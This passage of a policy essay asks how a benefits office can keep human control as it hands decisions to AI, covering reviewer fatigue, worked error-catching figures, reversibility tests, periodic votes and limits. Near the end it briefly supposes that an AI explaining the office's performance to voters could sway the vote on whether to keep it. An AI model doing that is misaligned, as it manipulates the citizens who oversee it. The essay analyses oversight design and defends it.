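The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objects that in pilots like Utah's, human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". But having a person approve every decision may not be safer, because people get tired. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) draw on the idea of a manager's *span of control*, the number of workers one person can manage effectively. They argue that it is crucial to establish how many AI agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors.

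Suppose an AI sends an official 400 decisions a day, of which 4 are wrong. If she spends a minute on each, she catches 20 percent of the errors. If she spends ten minutes, she catches 90 percent, but she has time for only 40 decisions. Over 100 days the AI makes 400 errors, and her options compare as follows:

| What the official checks | Errors caught out of 400 |
|---|---|
| All decisions, for one minute each | 80 |
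| 40 random decisions a day, for ten minutes each | 36 |
| The 40 riskiest decisions a day, which contain half the errors | 180 |

Having the official approve every decision works better here than checking a random sample, but much worse than carefully checking the riskiest decisions. It also means that she approves the 320 errors she misses. A claimant who complains will be told, truthfully, that an official approved the decision, and the office may see less need for other safeguards.

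Tomašev and colleagues also describe a *zone of indifference*, the range of instructions that people or AI systems carry out without critical thought once they have accepted someone's authority. A large gap in expertise can further reduce scrutiny, because junior staff hesitate to question a more capable colleague. The paper applies these ideas mainly to those who receive tasks, but an official who approves an expert machine's recommendations all day is in a similar position.

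The same can happen to a minister who has to approve each of the office's 100 handovers. By the 47th, the form looks like the previous 46, and she signs it. If the office consulted her only a few times, it could give her a full account of what the AI already does and what people can still reverse. Tomašev and colleagues recommend designing agents to stop and challenge requests that are permitted but ambiguous, or ask for human verification. The office could similarly let officials approve routine handovers and hold a full inquiry before any handover that removes a kind of appeal or the last staff who know how to do a job.

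Public Citizen still has a point about individual patients. A doctor who checks last week's sample can't protect someone who has already used the wrong medicine. That may be acceptable for a mild cream. But if the AI is about to stop a disabled person's only income, an official should decide first, and the office should employ enough officials to decide carefully.

### Testing whether people can go back

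A rule that people must be able to undo each step lets them correct a mistake, though they can't use it to find the best stage. Suppose the office starts with 1,000 officials, ten for each kind of decision, and loses ten with each handover. As in the earlier example, each trained official can train one newcomer a year. To restore all human decisions within a year, the office needs 500 trained officials, so it must stop at stage 50. Its value there is zero, but it can still return to stage 25 and regain 12.5. It could go further and still satisfy the rule by paying 500 officials to stay in practice, though it would then save less on salaries.

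People have to test the steps together, because testing them one at a time has the same fault as stepwise evaluation. At stage 95, the 50 remaining officials could easily train ten more within a year to take back any one kind of decision. Every handover would therefore pass if the office tested each one separately, but the office would need more than four years to take back all 95.

The office should also run the test in practice, for example by switching the AI off for two weeks and letting officials decide every claim. If claims pile up, the office will learn that it can't go back as quickly as it thought, and it will learn this while the AI is still available to clear the backlog. Claimants would wait longer during those two weeks, but officials could make urgent payments first.

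Being able to undo a task is different from being able to take it back from the AI. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter controls on tasks with irreversible effects, such as sending an email, than on reversible ones, such as drafting it. An office can take away an AI's permission to send emails in a minute, but it can't recall those already sent. A person can correct any draft, but if the AI drafts every ruling for ten years, nobody may know how to write one.

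Utah's pilots are easy to reverse in law, because the ordinary rules apply again as soon as an agreement ends. They are also easy to reverse in practice, since doctors still treat most patients without these systems. If AI wrote most prescriptions, a return to full human review would need far more doctors than the state could quickly find.

### Putting the total to a vote

How well a vote works depends on which options voters compare. In the earlier example, 100 citizens each think a different handover goes too far, so every handover passes by 99 votes to 1. If they vote after every ten handovers on whether to keep the latest ten, they approve each group by 90 to 10 and still reach stage 100. If they instead choose between the present stage and stage 0, the vote is tied at stage 50 and goes 60 to 40 for stage 0 at stage 60.

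On the invented curve, voters who compare the present stage with those at earlier votes notice nothing wrong at stage 30, because it is worth the same as stage 20. At stage 40 they notice a fall of 4 and stop. They can recover that loss by going back to stage 30, if the office still can. If they voted only every 25 handovers, they would discover at stage 50 that all the gains were gone.

A vote has more force if permission expires without it. Utah's agreements last at most 12 months, and the policy office may grant up to two one-year extensions. A law allowing AI to decide benefit claims could expire every five years unless renewed, so that its supporters would have to defend the whole arrangement each time. Without an expiry date, opponents have to campaign to end something most people have got used to.

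Regular votes don't protect everyone. Taxpayers outnumber disabled claimants and may vote to save money by ending claimants' appeals, so claimants also need rights that a simple majority can't remove. And if voters rely on an AI to explain how the office is doing, the AI may influence the vote on whether to keep it.

### When a limit costs too much

A limit also preserves whatever is wrong with the present arrangement. Suppose the loss of agency is only a quarter as large as the invented curve assumes. Stage 100 is then the best stage, worth 50, and an office that stops at stage 25 forgoes about 28. If the invented curve is right, the same limit prevents a fall of 112.5. A legislature that can only choose between stopping at stage 25 and going all the way should therefore stop if it thinks the invented curve has more than a 20 percent chance of being right. If it can raise the limit later,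 stopping by mistake only delays the gain.

In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test as a check on this kind of caution. People who oppose a change in one direction should ask whether a change in the opposite direction would be an improvement. If they think both would be bad, they should explain why the present position is best. A limit of 25 passes the test on the invented curve because value falls on either side of it. Someone who wants to keep the office at stage 0 has to explain why officials should have neither less nor more software than they use now.

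New evidence can justify moving a limit, as in the example of the audits. But if a later majority raises the limit from 25 to 30, and its successors keep raising it by 5, the office will reach stage 100 after 15 extensions. Each legislature should therefore compare the proposed limit with stage 0 and the best stage so far, not just with the previous limit. It could also require two votes to change the limit, with an election in between, which would delay a justified change by a few years. People who object that limits bind future voters should object even more to stage 100, since future voters can repeal a limit but can't reverse stage 100.

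Limits are hardest to defend when rivals don't share them. Anthropic has safety plans that it expects to achieve whatever other companies do. It also makes more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following" them unilaterally. Its reason is that if responsible developers fell behind, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Competitive pressure makes this a serious reason, but every company can use it, and if they all do, none will stop. A company could instead promise to stop at a stated point if its main rivals do the same. It gives up little if they refuse, but if they agree, each company will need some way to check that the others have stopped.

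A benefits office is under much less pressure to automate than a company, because its claimants can't switch to another country's office. A government can therefore limit what the office hands over to AI, even while the country's companies compete to automate. The government will spend more on officials than one without such a limit, and it can decide whether human appeals are worth the money.
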